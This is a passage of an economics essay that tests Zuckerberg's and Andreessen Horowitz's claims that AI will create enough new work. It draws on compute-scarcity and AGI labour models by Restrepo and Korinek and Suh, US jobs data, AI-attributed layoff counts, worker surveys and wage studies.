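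New technologies can take decades to have their full effect on jobs. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) summarises a study by Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Restrepo, who traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. A technology's overall presence in the labour market peaked 35 years after its introduction, when someone who was 40 at the start would be 75. The share of jobs associated with a new technology that required a college degree fell from 57% at the start to 34% eighty years later.

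New jobs start to appear well before the peak, and AI is spreading faster than most of those 6,259 technologies did. Faster spread brings both new work and displacement sooner. Zuckerberg's view depends on people gaining new abilities before their present jobs change, and past technologies offer little evidence for that order. When AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% within a decade.

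### More companies, but perhaps not more jobs

Zuckerberg expects new work to come from more, smaller companies. He says companies shrank when tech companies succeeded industrial giants, and he expects them to shrink again, which he writes "implies a larger number of companies with fewer people each". That follows only if total employment stays the same, which is what he is trying to show. A thousand companies with 20 workers each employ 20,000 people. If the average falls to five workers, keeping employment the same takes 4,000 companies. If there are only 2,000, the number of companies has doubled but half the jobs have gone.

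The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) thinks the boom has begun. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from May 2026, the firm says that business formation is "already exploding" and goes together with AI adoption, and that the number of new apps is growing by 60% a year. But it doesn't report how many people the new businesses employ, and the new apps may not earn anyone a living.

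The usual US measure of business formation is the Census Bureau's count of applications for an employer tax number. Most applications never lead to a payroll, and most American businesses have no employees. Applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so today's high level isn't in itself a sign of AI's effect. Only a further rise could be one, and even then the same kinds of people might be starting companies and trying AI for unrelated reasons.

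New companies and new jobs can come apart in several ways. Suppose the bookkeeper applies for a tax number in each of these cases.

| What happens | New companies | Change in people at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps her job and starts a weekend business | 1 | 0 |
| Her employer dismisses her and buys the same hours from her company | 1 | 0 |
| She is out of work and starts selling forecasts that shops used to go without | 1 | +1 |
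| She does that and hires two people who were also out of work | 1 | +3 |
| She is out of work and takes the clients of two bookkeepers, who close down | 1, with 2 closures | −1 |

The count of applications rises by one in every row. To test Zuckerberg's forecast, we'd need to know how many new companies hire, whether total employment in young companies is growing, and how much one-person businesses earn. We'd also have to subtract the jobs that new companies take from older ones. Neither Meta nor a16z provides any of these numbers, so the forecast is still a guess, though there are some encouraging signs.

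A boom in very small companies could even reduce employment. Zuckerberg expects "small numbers of people" with AI agents to run companies "at significant scale". If one person with agents wins all the customers of a company that employs twenty, that person can do far more than before, but the economy has nineteen fewer jobs. Some jobs would come back elsewhere as customers spent the money they saved on other things, but how many would depend on whether those things need people to produce them.

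### Work in and around data centres

The clearest job creation from AI so far is in building the infrastructure for it. a16z says data-centre construction and electrification have set off a rush for skilled tradespeople that should last at least until the end of the decade. It also calls AI investment the only source of job growth outside healthcare, though the essay's text gives no employment figures for either claim. Zuckerberg writes that carpenters, electricians and construction workers are in short supply, and that Meta offers free training and guaranteed jobs where it builds.

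Most of this is more of the same work rather than new kinds of work. An electrician who wires a data centre uses much the same skills as one who wires a hospital. The distinction matters for the forecast because new kinds of work can outlast the investment that created them, while construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

The shortage also means the number of people on data-centre sites overstates the jobs created. If every electrician in a county already has work, a new data centre has to hire them away from other projects until more people have trained. Zuckerberg's example of Richland Parish, Louisiana, has the same problem. Tax revenue from Meta's data centre there paid for a $50,000 bonus for each teacher, and the superintendent told the company that teachers were moving in from across the country. Other school districts presumably lost those teachers.

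Investment in AI may create new occupations. Autor and colleagues found that US government spending on new factories during the Second World War led to new kinds of work. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, Autor says that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations". Data centres are a very large investment, and Zuckerberg already lists data-centre operators among the occupations that did not exist a generation ago. But wartime factories needed huge numbers of workers after they opened, whereas a finished data centre needs few people for its cost. I expect new specialities in cooling, power and maintenance, but not enough to replace much office work.

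### Unlimited wants

All these forecasts rest on a more general argument that people will always want more. Zuckerberg writes of "an infinite demand for new experiences" and says there are many more valuable companies and services to build than people can build today. a16z makes the argument at greater length and accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so whatever machines do leaves less for people. The economist David Schloss coined the term in 1891.

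A lot of historical evidence supports the argument. The share of American workers in farming fell from around a third in the early twentieth century to about 2% in 2017, without permanent mass unemployment. Keynes predicted that automation would bring a 15-hour working week, but people mostly chose to produce and buy more. As food got cheaper, they spent more on health, education, travel and pets. The firm admits in a footnote that demand for particular goods has limits, since few households want a third car, but it rejects as absurd the idea that we have nearly run out of uses for thinking.

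I think it's right on that last point. We could easily want far more legal advice, medical research or custom software than we now buy, but that would create jobs only if people produced it. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues explain that technology can reduce the demand for labour even if the amount of work isn't fixed, because machines become the cheaper way to do the tasks. They cite Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced on farms. People wanted many more fields ploughed and goods moved than before, but they stopped using horses to do it.

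Suppose customers would pay up to $100 for a session with a "personal biologist", one of Zuckerberg's future occupations. A person can provide a session for $60. An AI agent can provide one of the same quality for $5. Demand for the service is enormous, but nobody gets a job from it unless customers will pay at least $55 extra to deal with a person. More generally, let w be the hourly wage, h the number of units a person makes in an hour, c the cost of a unit from AI, and p the extra that customers will pay for human work. New demand employs people when

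w / h ≤ c + p

and when customers are willing to pay the human price at all. Better tools can help by raising h, if AI still needs a person to use it well. But AI progress also tends to lower c. Wages can fall to restore the inequality, but people have to live on them, and Autor and colleagues note that the wage at which labour can compete with ever cheaper machines may be too low for that. Limits on computing power could keep c high, which is why Zuckerberg's argument about scarcity matters.

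His own essay contains good examples of wants that grow without creating jobs. He promises everyone a tutor and coach with "a PhD in every subject", so that all students get the extra help that now goes only to those whose parents can pay. This would be wonderful, but while it would mean far more tutoring, it would most likely also mean fewer paid tutors, because some families who hire one now would stop.

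The term p deserves more attention than it usually gets. People pay for human company, taste and performance even when cheaper substitutes exist. They go to concerts although recordings sound better, and consult sommeliers although there are cheaper ways to choose a wine. The many new job titles with no link to technology suggest that richer societies keep finding more of this work. It could employ a lot of people if AI makes goods and routine services cheap and the gains reach enough customers to leave them with money to spend. But the pay may be modest. In the 2011–2023 data, new work without a link to technology paid only about 1% more than similar old work.

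The historical examples from a16z are also weaker than they first look. The essay says that spreadsheets led to "an explosion of bookkeepers", and then that the US lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Only the second claim fits Autor and Thompson's figures, which show bookkeeping employment falling. That claim implies a net gain of about half a million jobs, but financial analysts usually need a degree, so many bookkeepers probably didn't become analysts.

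The firm's example of travel agents raises the same issue. Travel agency payrolls are about half of what they were in 2000, while weekly earnings in the industry rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. The essay concludes that the agents who left found work elsewhere, because the share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000. That share shows that the economy as a whole created enough jobs, but not where those agents went or what they earned. Some may have retired early or taken worse jobs, while younger people filled the better ones.

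*The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI companies, but adds that this doesn't make the unlimited-wants argument wrong. In the same article, Korinek raises the more serious objection that if developers succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". The unlimited-wants argument worked for tractors, spreadsheets and booking websites because each took over a limited set of tasks, and displaced workers could move to other work, nearly all of which people still did better than machines. If AI becomes good at most of the new tasks too, jobs can decline even if wants stay unlimited.

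AI still often fails at long projects, and people have to do most physical work, so there is plenty of room for new human tasks now. The argument from unlimited wants is therefore a fairly good guide to the next few years, but a poor guide to a world with the superintelligence Zuckerberg expects.

### Conditions for job creation

New work will make up for the jobs that AI displaces if:

- customers have the money and the desire to buy new things, beyond what they already buy;
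- people can do some of the work involved more cheaply than AI, or customers will pay extra for a person;
- this remains true for long enough to make learning the work worthwhile;
- companies create such tasks at least as fast as they automate existing ones;
- the people who need jobs can learn the new tasks, and can get to where the work is, before they run out of savings.

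## Whether scarce computing power protects jobs

People can compete with AI on cost only while AI is expensive enough to run, and Zuckerberg thinks limited computing capacity, or compute, will always keep it expensive. He writes in Meta's essay that the amount of compute will be finite "no matter how intelligent AI becomes". Using it for one purpose therefore means giving up another, and the value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost. He argues that if people can use AI to invent very valuable things, it will make more sense to use compute for that than for automating existing jobs.

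This is an argument from comparative advantage, an idea economists first used to explain international trade. The economics writer Noah Smith explains it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post on the blog Noahpinion that he republished with clarifications in 2026. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour of typing is an hour he can't spend on deals. The investor is better at both jobs, but the secretary gives up less by typing and so has the comparative advantage in it.

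The same could be true of an AI that is better than people at everything, as long as something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute is such a limit, because human brains don't use any. The argument is a good answer to the claim that people must become unemployable once machines outperform them, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining work will pay well.

### Bidding for an hour of compute

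Suppose an hour of compute can either earn $50 in drug design or do an hour of a clerk's work, and the clerk costs $20 an hour. To replace the clerk, the employer would have to outbid the drug company, paying $50 to save $20. So the clerk keeps the job, even though AI could do it.

Then companies build more data centres. The drug designers buy all the compute they want, and the best remaining use of it earns only $15 an hour. The employer can now pay just over $15 to save $20, so the clerk either loses the job or accepts a wage of about $15 or less.

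AI can also become cheaper without new data centres if it needs less compute for the same work. Suppose an hour of compute costs r and AI needs α hours of compute to do an hour of the clerk's work. If compute is the only cost and the AI's work is equally good, the clerk can't earn more than α × r an hour.

| Price of an hour of compute (r) | Hours of compute needed (α) | Most the clerk can earn | Clerk at $20 an hour |
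| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 1 | $50 | Keeps the job |
| $15 | 1 | $15 | Loses the job or takes a pay cut |
| $50 | 0.3 | $15 | Loses the job or takes a pay cut |
| $150 | 0.3 | $45 | Keeps the job |

In the last row, inventions have become so valuable that the price of compute has risen almost as fast as AI has become more efficient, so the cap stays well above the clerk's wage. Zuckerberg's argument depends on this outcome. Otherwise, scarcity may preserve the job at lower pay. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

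Zuckerberg also assumes that compute will go wherever it creates the most value. Meta plans to auction extra compute so that it serves "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but an auction gives it to the highest bidders. An employer who replaces a clerk saves money immediately, while an inventor may wait years for a return and then lose much of it to imitators. An employer seeking a modest payroll cut can therefore outbid someone working on a very valuable invention. If prices did steer compute towards invention, it would matter less which developers lead, and that is in tension with Zuckerberg's sixth premise.

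### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models what happens to the wage cap as compute keeps growing. His two main assumptions are that AI eventually becomes able to do all economically valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of compute (his definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

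He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, but it can grow while the amount of supplementary work stays the same. AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

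Y = A × (Q + C)

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to reproduce everything workers do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers together earn A × C, so their share of income is C / (Q + C).

Suppose A is $20 and C is 100 units. If Q is also 100, output is $4,000 and workers get half of it. If Q grows to 9,900, output rises to $200,000, but workers still earn $2,000 in total, which is now 1% of output. Their pay hasn't fallen, but it no longer grows with the economy, and nearly all the income goes to the owners of compute.

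Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least what they could earn there. This protects workers as a group, but an individual worker's wages could still fall. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if workers in the zone would have to compete with AI for other scarce resources.

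The model supports Zuckerberg on the speed of the change. If scarce compute limits automation, total wages rise throughout the transition, and pay in each occupation changes gradually as AI takes over its tasks. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, companies automate each task as soon as AI learns to do it, and some workers' pay drops suddenly.

It gives him less support on where the compute will go. In an extended version, AI also does science, and a parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2. Output grows by 5% a year if all the compute goes to science, by 10% if it all goes to production, and by 15% if some goes to each. An efficient economy may favour science at first, but in the long run it divides compute between the two. With a 2% discount rate and logarithmic utility, both fairly ordinary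 assumptions, Restrepo's formula allocates about 29% of the compute to science.

Invention can also help workers by raising the output from each unit of compute, which raises the wage cap. In the same example, wages would grow by 5% a year while output grew by 15%. This seems a better argument for Zuckerberg's view than the one he makes, because it works even if companies automate everything they can. But labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

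Smith writes in Noahpinion that no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society will bid up the price of AI's best uses without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of a unit of compute falls to a floor and rises again only if technology keeps improving.

### When more compute helps workers

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, without assuming that machines will eventually be able to do them all. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks, and the result depends on how many very hard tasks there are.

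| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
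| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail stays out of reach | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Labour starts with 66% of income in all four scenarios. Its share declines only slightly under business as usual, but falls towards zero in both AGI scenarios as the number of machines grows.

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people, because too many people crowd into those tasks. Some then have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. In the model, this happens when the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds machines' share of the total supply of machines and labour. The simulations start with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, so the threshold is 4.6 / 5.6, or about 82% of tasks. With nine units of machinery, it would be 90%.

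More machines therefore make it harder for automation to push wages down. Korinek and Suh apply this to compute by supposing that AI suddenly becomes able to do a large batch of tasks. At first there is no compute to spare, so people keep doing them. As companies add compute, wages fall. But once compute has replaced everyone in those tasks, adding more raises wages, because it makes the work that people still do more valuable.

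A clerk whose tasks are in the batch benefits from the shortage of compute, while an electrician whose tasks are outside it would be better off if the shortage ended. The model treats all workers as interchangeable, so in the model the clerk would also gain from the end of the shortage, after switching to other work. Real clerks can't easily retrain as electricians, so the shortage mainly gives them more time to adjust.

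Shortages of resources other than computing power can hurt everyone. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals that accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour earns no more than machines do. Smith has a similar worry about energy and land. Horses were still good at pulling things after cars appeared, but keeping them took urban land and human labour that had better uses. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

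### Dearer chips, cheaper AI

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of compute tripled in 2025, and that by the end of that year companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

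Demand grew even faster for a while. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But the shortage may be easing. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

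Even at $2.74 an hour per H100, the clerk's hourly wage would rent about seven of the chips. AI would cost more than the clerk only if it needed more than seven H100s running for a full hour to do an hour of the clerk's work. That is a lot of computation for routine paperwork, so scarce compute probably offers the clerk little protection already. If AI still can't do the whole job, the reason is more likely to be reliability than price.

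AI also needs less compute over time to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. For other benchmarks and performance levels, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports slower declines within price tiers, with the price per token (a short piece of text) halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Models in a tier can also improve, so these figures may understate how fast a given ability gets cheaper.

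If AI can do an expert's work today but costs ten times the expert's pay, and its price falls 40-fold a year, it would match the expert's pay in about seven months. If the price falls ninefold a year, it would take just over a year, and if the price halves every 1.1 years, it would take about three years and eight months. Benchmark questions are simpler than jobs, so the slower estimates may be more realistic.

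New abilities can also be expensive at first. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that recent training methods improve models mostly by helping them make good use of longer outputs, which take more compute every time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability still falls fast. Both points could be right, in which case compute costs would protect people doing the hardest work, but only for a few years.

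If AI needs as much computation as a human brain, replacing every worker would take far more compute than exists today. Restrepo uses estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, replacing three billion workers would take 300 to 300,000 times the world's AI compute in 2025, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts at roughly 10^22 operations per second. If compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach that level in six to fourteen years.

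This calculation is very rough. AI may need much less computation than a brain for many tasks, which would shorten the time, but growth in compute may slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI thinks the leading developers can't keep up their recent growth for long unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Scarce compute could plausibly protect employment as a whole for a decade, but particular office jobs for only a few months.

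### Keeping people for other reasons

Governments could reserve some work for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* calls these "nostalgic jobs" and gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. In one simulation, a government slows automation from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. But society gives up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it. Korinek and Suh also expect some of these limits to become hard to defend. For example, defendants might ask for AI judges if they were clearly fairer than human ones.

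Customers may also prefer people to AI. Restrepo doubts they would if the AI service were much better, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His doubt is more convincing for medicine than for concerts, and he expects hospitality and live performance to stay human because they may take a lot of compute to reproduce and be unnecessary for growth. Fortune (2026) summarises his view as being that most human work isn't important enough to automate.

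That may save jobs, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. In Restrepo's model, companies leave supplementary work to people because people do it for less than the compute would cost. Smith is more hopeful, and imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. As with the personal biologist, this depends on how much extra people will pay to see a human.

Finally, AI may remain unable to do some work, or need enormous amounts of compute for it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* extends Restrepo's model to physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, often take machines far more computation than mathematics or logic. If essential physical work needs enough compute, people can go on doing it for a long time and keep a real share of income. They keep that share permanently only if machines never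 become able to do the work or compute stops growing.

Checking AI's work may also need people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the main limit on growth is the cost of human verification, since companies that use more AI than people can check will produce work that only looks useful. This could create demand for experienced staff, such as an accountant who can tell when a forecast is wrong, but it would help clerks less. Anthropic's employees also already use agents to review other agents' work, so some of the checking may not need people.

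## What national labour statistics show

Zuckerberg's appeal to "recent statistics" is the easiest part of his argument to check against official data. The latest jobs report from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, published on 4 December 2026, offers some support to both optimists and pessimists. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) gives the main figures.

| | November 2026 | For comparison |
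| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs on payrolls | Down 6,000 in the month | Economists expected a gain of about 90,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.5% a year earlier |
| People unemployed | 6.9 million | 7.8 million a year earlier |
| Average hourly pay | Up 3.0% over the year | Inflation near 4% |

The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, which is tiny next to the more than 160 million people at work there, and one month's figure is weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) first estimated a gain of 165,000 jobs for October, but PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions have since taken 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October. The fall in pay is clearer bad news, because hourly pay after inflation was about 1% lower than a year before.

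### How hiring can stall while unemployment falls

The number of jobs comes from a survey of employers, while the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households. The rate is the share of the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) that is out of work. It can fall without any new jobs if the labour force shrinks.

Suppose a town has 955 people in work and 45 looking for it, so unemployment is 4.5%. Over a year, 20 workers retire and 10 newcomers start looking for jobs. Employers fill only 15 of the 20 vacancies. The town now has 950 people in work and 40 looking, so it has lost five jobs, but unemployment has fallen to 4.0%.

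Something similar is probably happening nationally. Bill Adams, the chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Newsweek that the country needs fewer new jobs to maintain full employment because of an ageing workforce and lower immigration. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that the share of adults in the labour force fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in September 2026, a difference of about 2.2 million people. Some of them retired or went back to study. Others may have given up looking for work, and a clerk who loses her job to AI and stops looking no longer counts as unemployed.

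The surveys also differ in that only the household survey includes the self-employed. If Zuckerberg is right that many people will leave large companies to run their own tiny businesses, payrolls could stagnate while unemployment stays low. The November report fits that pattern, but ageing and lower immigration would explain it just as well, so it isn't evidence for his view.

These figures also don't isolate AI's effect. If AI had put 500,000 people out of work and all of them were still looking, the unemployment rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference that other changes in the economy could easily hide. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, from September 2026, the labour economist Guy Berger lists inflation, long-term interest rates and energy prices among the risks to employment. Data-centre construction, by contrast, supports employment. The payroll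 and unemployment figures therefore don't show anything specific about automation or capability growth, though they do rule out mass unemployment so far.

### Is the mix of jobs changing unusually fast?

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, looks for AI's effect on jobs by tracking changes in the mix of occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, occupations exposed to it should shrink as a share of employment, and the mix should change faster than it did during the spread of earlier technologies such as computers and the internet.

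A common measure of change in the mix of occupations is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If bookkeepers fall from 10% to 8% of a town's workers while electricians rise from 20% to 22%, and nothing else changes, that share is 2%.

In the lab's first report, from October 2025, the researchers found a labour market characterised "broadly by stability", according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The data covered the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, up to about August 2025, and are reasonable evidence against large-scale automation up to then. But at Anthropic, the big changes in engineers' work and in junior hiring came later, after December 2025.

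The measure also can't detect changes within an occupation, such as a bookkeeper's move from invoices to forecasts. A small group, such as beginners, could lose many openings without changing the national mix of occupations much.

Interim results from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago are also reassuring about jobs. Employment in the occupations where AI is most applicable grew overall from 2019, including by 26% for management analysts and 28% for web developers and digital designers. These jobs may have grown because AI helped the people in them, or because companies wanted more consultants and websites anyway. The comparison also starts more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so some of the growth can't be due to ChatGPT.

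*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found more movement by looking at individual workers. It combined the national household survey with government data on vacancies and hiring, and compared workers by AI exposure and adoption. Since large language models arrived, job-finding and employer-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for others. But those workers have become noticeably more likely to change what they do within the same job.

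Both results are consistent with stable overall employment, which can last for a while if employers keep their staff but hire fewer new people. Job-seekers then find it harder to get hired, while existing staff take on different work. The decline in job-finding may reflect automation, and the change in activities could reflect either automation or capability growth. To explain the change in activities, researchers would need to know whether people had moved to work they couldn't do before or only to the tasks AI had not taken over.

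### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October, and blamed AI for 28% of them (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The table combines the firm's figures from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), from CME Group (2026) and from the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The figures for August to October are what remains after subtracting the other months.

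| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to July | 112,713 | 24% |
| May alone | 38,579 | 40% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

The year's total is 160% higher than in the same months of 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says the mix of companies blaming AI has also changed. In November it included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

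These numbers would bear directly on automation if the employers' explanations were reliable. There are several reasons to doubt that they are:

- The firm records the reason an employer gives and doesn't check it. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.
- "AI" can mean that a company needs money for AI. Meta's May layoffs are an example.
- An announced cut may be years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group warns that the count mixes cuts planned for different times.
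- A few large announcements can dominate a month. The November figure was more than 16 times October's, and AI's abilities didn't grow 16-fold in four weeks.

The count can also be too low, because an employer that stops replacing bookkeepers who leave may not announce it. Anthropic's interviews with its business customers suggest that leaving such jobs unfilled is more common than layoffs.

Even at face value, the numbers are small. If everyone counted in the year's AI-related cuts had lost their job and remained unemployed, they would account for less than 0.1 percentage points of the unemployment rate. In September, Berger reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen below 200,000 a week, which he considered very low. The AI-related cuts announced in eleven months are comparable to about one week of claims at that level.

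Announced job cuts for all reasons are down 41% from the first eleven months of 2025, but this isn't good evidence that AI is harmless. More than half of the drop came from government cuts, which fell 92% from an exceptionally high level. Cuts in technology rose 16%.

Insurance is worth watching because layoff announcements and employment data both point to a decline in jobs. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record, and employment in the industry has fallen for 13 months in a row. The insurer Allstate is cutting staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Automation is a plausible explanation for the decline, but nobody has yet separated its effect from the industry's other reasons for cutting staff.

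The Census Bureau asks a broad sample of firms about AI use and headcount, so its data don't depend on which companies make announcements and can include firms that hired more people because of AI. But each firm can answer only for itself. If a bookkeeper's customers leave for a rival that uses AI, the rival may truthfully report that it has cut no jobs, while her employer blames weak demand. Managers also can't tell from headcount whether AI did tasks for their staff or helped them do more.

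### What workers report

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026 for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, who described the results in The Conversation later in August. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and another 3% to 4% weren't sure. About 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI models, and 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

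According to the blog SmarterArticles, 3% of everyone in work is about 4.9 million people. Because the survey's sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.4 million to 6.5 million. The central estimate is roughly 23 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. Some workers may wrongly blame AI, and many employers may not mention it.

Nobody in the sample was out of work, so the survey missed the people displacement had hurt most. Including them might not change the percentage much, since even if a tenth of the country's unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the share would rise only from 3% to about 3.3%. But it would show more about the consequences of displacement, because everyone in the 3% had found work again and the survey can't show how many others had not.

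The 6% who reported a new kind of job may also be too high a figure. It would mean nearly ten million people in about three years, whereas Autor and colleagues' figure for all new kinds of work together was only about 3.7% of workers per decade. Official lists of job titles grow slowly and AI is spreading quickly, which could explain some of the gap, but a gap that large suggests that many people counted existing jobs that now involve some AI.

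Other surveys show how much the wording matters. SmarterArticles describes a Gallup survey from February in which 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. In a commercial survey of 1,000 laid-off workers in July, 53% thought automation or AI had contributed to their job loss, but 22% said their employer had confirmed it. Asking for the main reason sets a stricter test than asking whether AI contributed, and workers often know only what their employer told them.

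Dixon asked about both displacement (lost jobs) and new work (new jobs). The 9% who advanced come closest to Zuckerberg's idea of growing capability, since Dixon's example of advancement was through a worker's own AI skills. A promotion shows that an employer valued those skills, but it doesn't measure how much more the worker could do.

### Lower pay without fewer jobs

If AI affects pay before it affects employment, job counts will miss much of its effect. Edlich and Slok (2026) found such a pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for Apollo. Using data from 2015 to 2025, they divided 321 occupations by how much their workers actually used Claude and compared how pay changed in the high-use and low-use groups after 2023. They allowed for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affected every occupation in a given year. They estimate a "6.7%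 decline in real wage growth" in the high-use group and no detectable effect on employment.

The wording is confusing, but the paper's cost estimate helps clarify it. Edlich and Slok put lost pay at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. So the result seems to mean that real pay ended up 6.7% lower than it would have been, not that a 3% raise shrank to 2.8%.

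Pay fell most for low-paid workers, by 10.7% in the bottom quarter of occupations by wage and by 24.3% in service work, while the effect on top earners was not significant. AI is unlikely to explain all of the 24.3% fall. After the pandemic, restaurants and hotels raised pay unusually fast because they couldn't find staff, and most of those jobs involve little AI. Pay in low-paid jobs exposed to AI would have fallen behind pay in restaurants and hotels even without ChatGPT.

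Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, reach a similar result with different methods. They ranked jobs by exposure and compared one near the top (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th). Pay in the more exposed job was 4.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, and employment didn't detectably change. This estimate comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, the government's large survey of pay by occupation.

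That survey is hard to use for studying change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics designed it to measure pay in detail across hundreds of occupations, so each year's estimates combine six half-yearly rounds of employer responses. The May 2023 estimates, for instance, include only one round from after ChatGPT's release. Pay changes during the pandemic could therefore still affect the figures after 2023, and researchers who compare figures from before and after the release could mistake those changes for an effect of AI.

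Azar and colleagues also used data from the company Revelio, which don't have this problem. The same difference in exposure was associated with an 8.7% fall in advertised pay and a 10.8% fall in starting pay. Larger falls for new hires make the wage result more believable, because it is easier for companies to offer a newcomer a lower salary than to cut an existing employee's. But pay in the exposed jobs could still have fallen for other reasons. The technology industry, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies of this kind can't separate AI from other influences on the economy.

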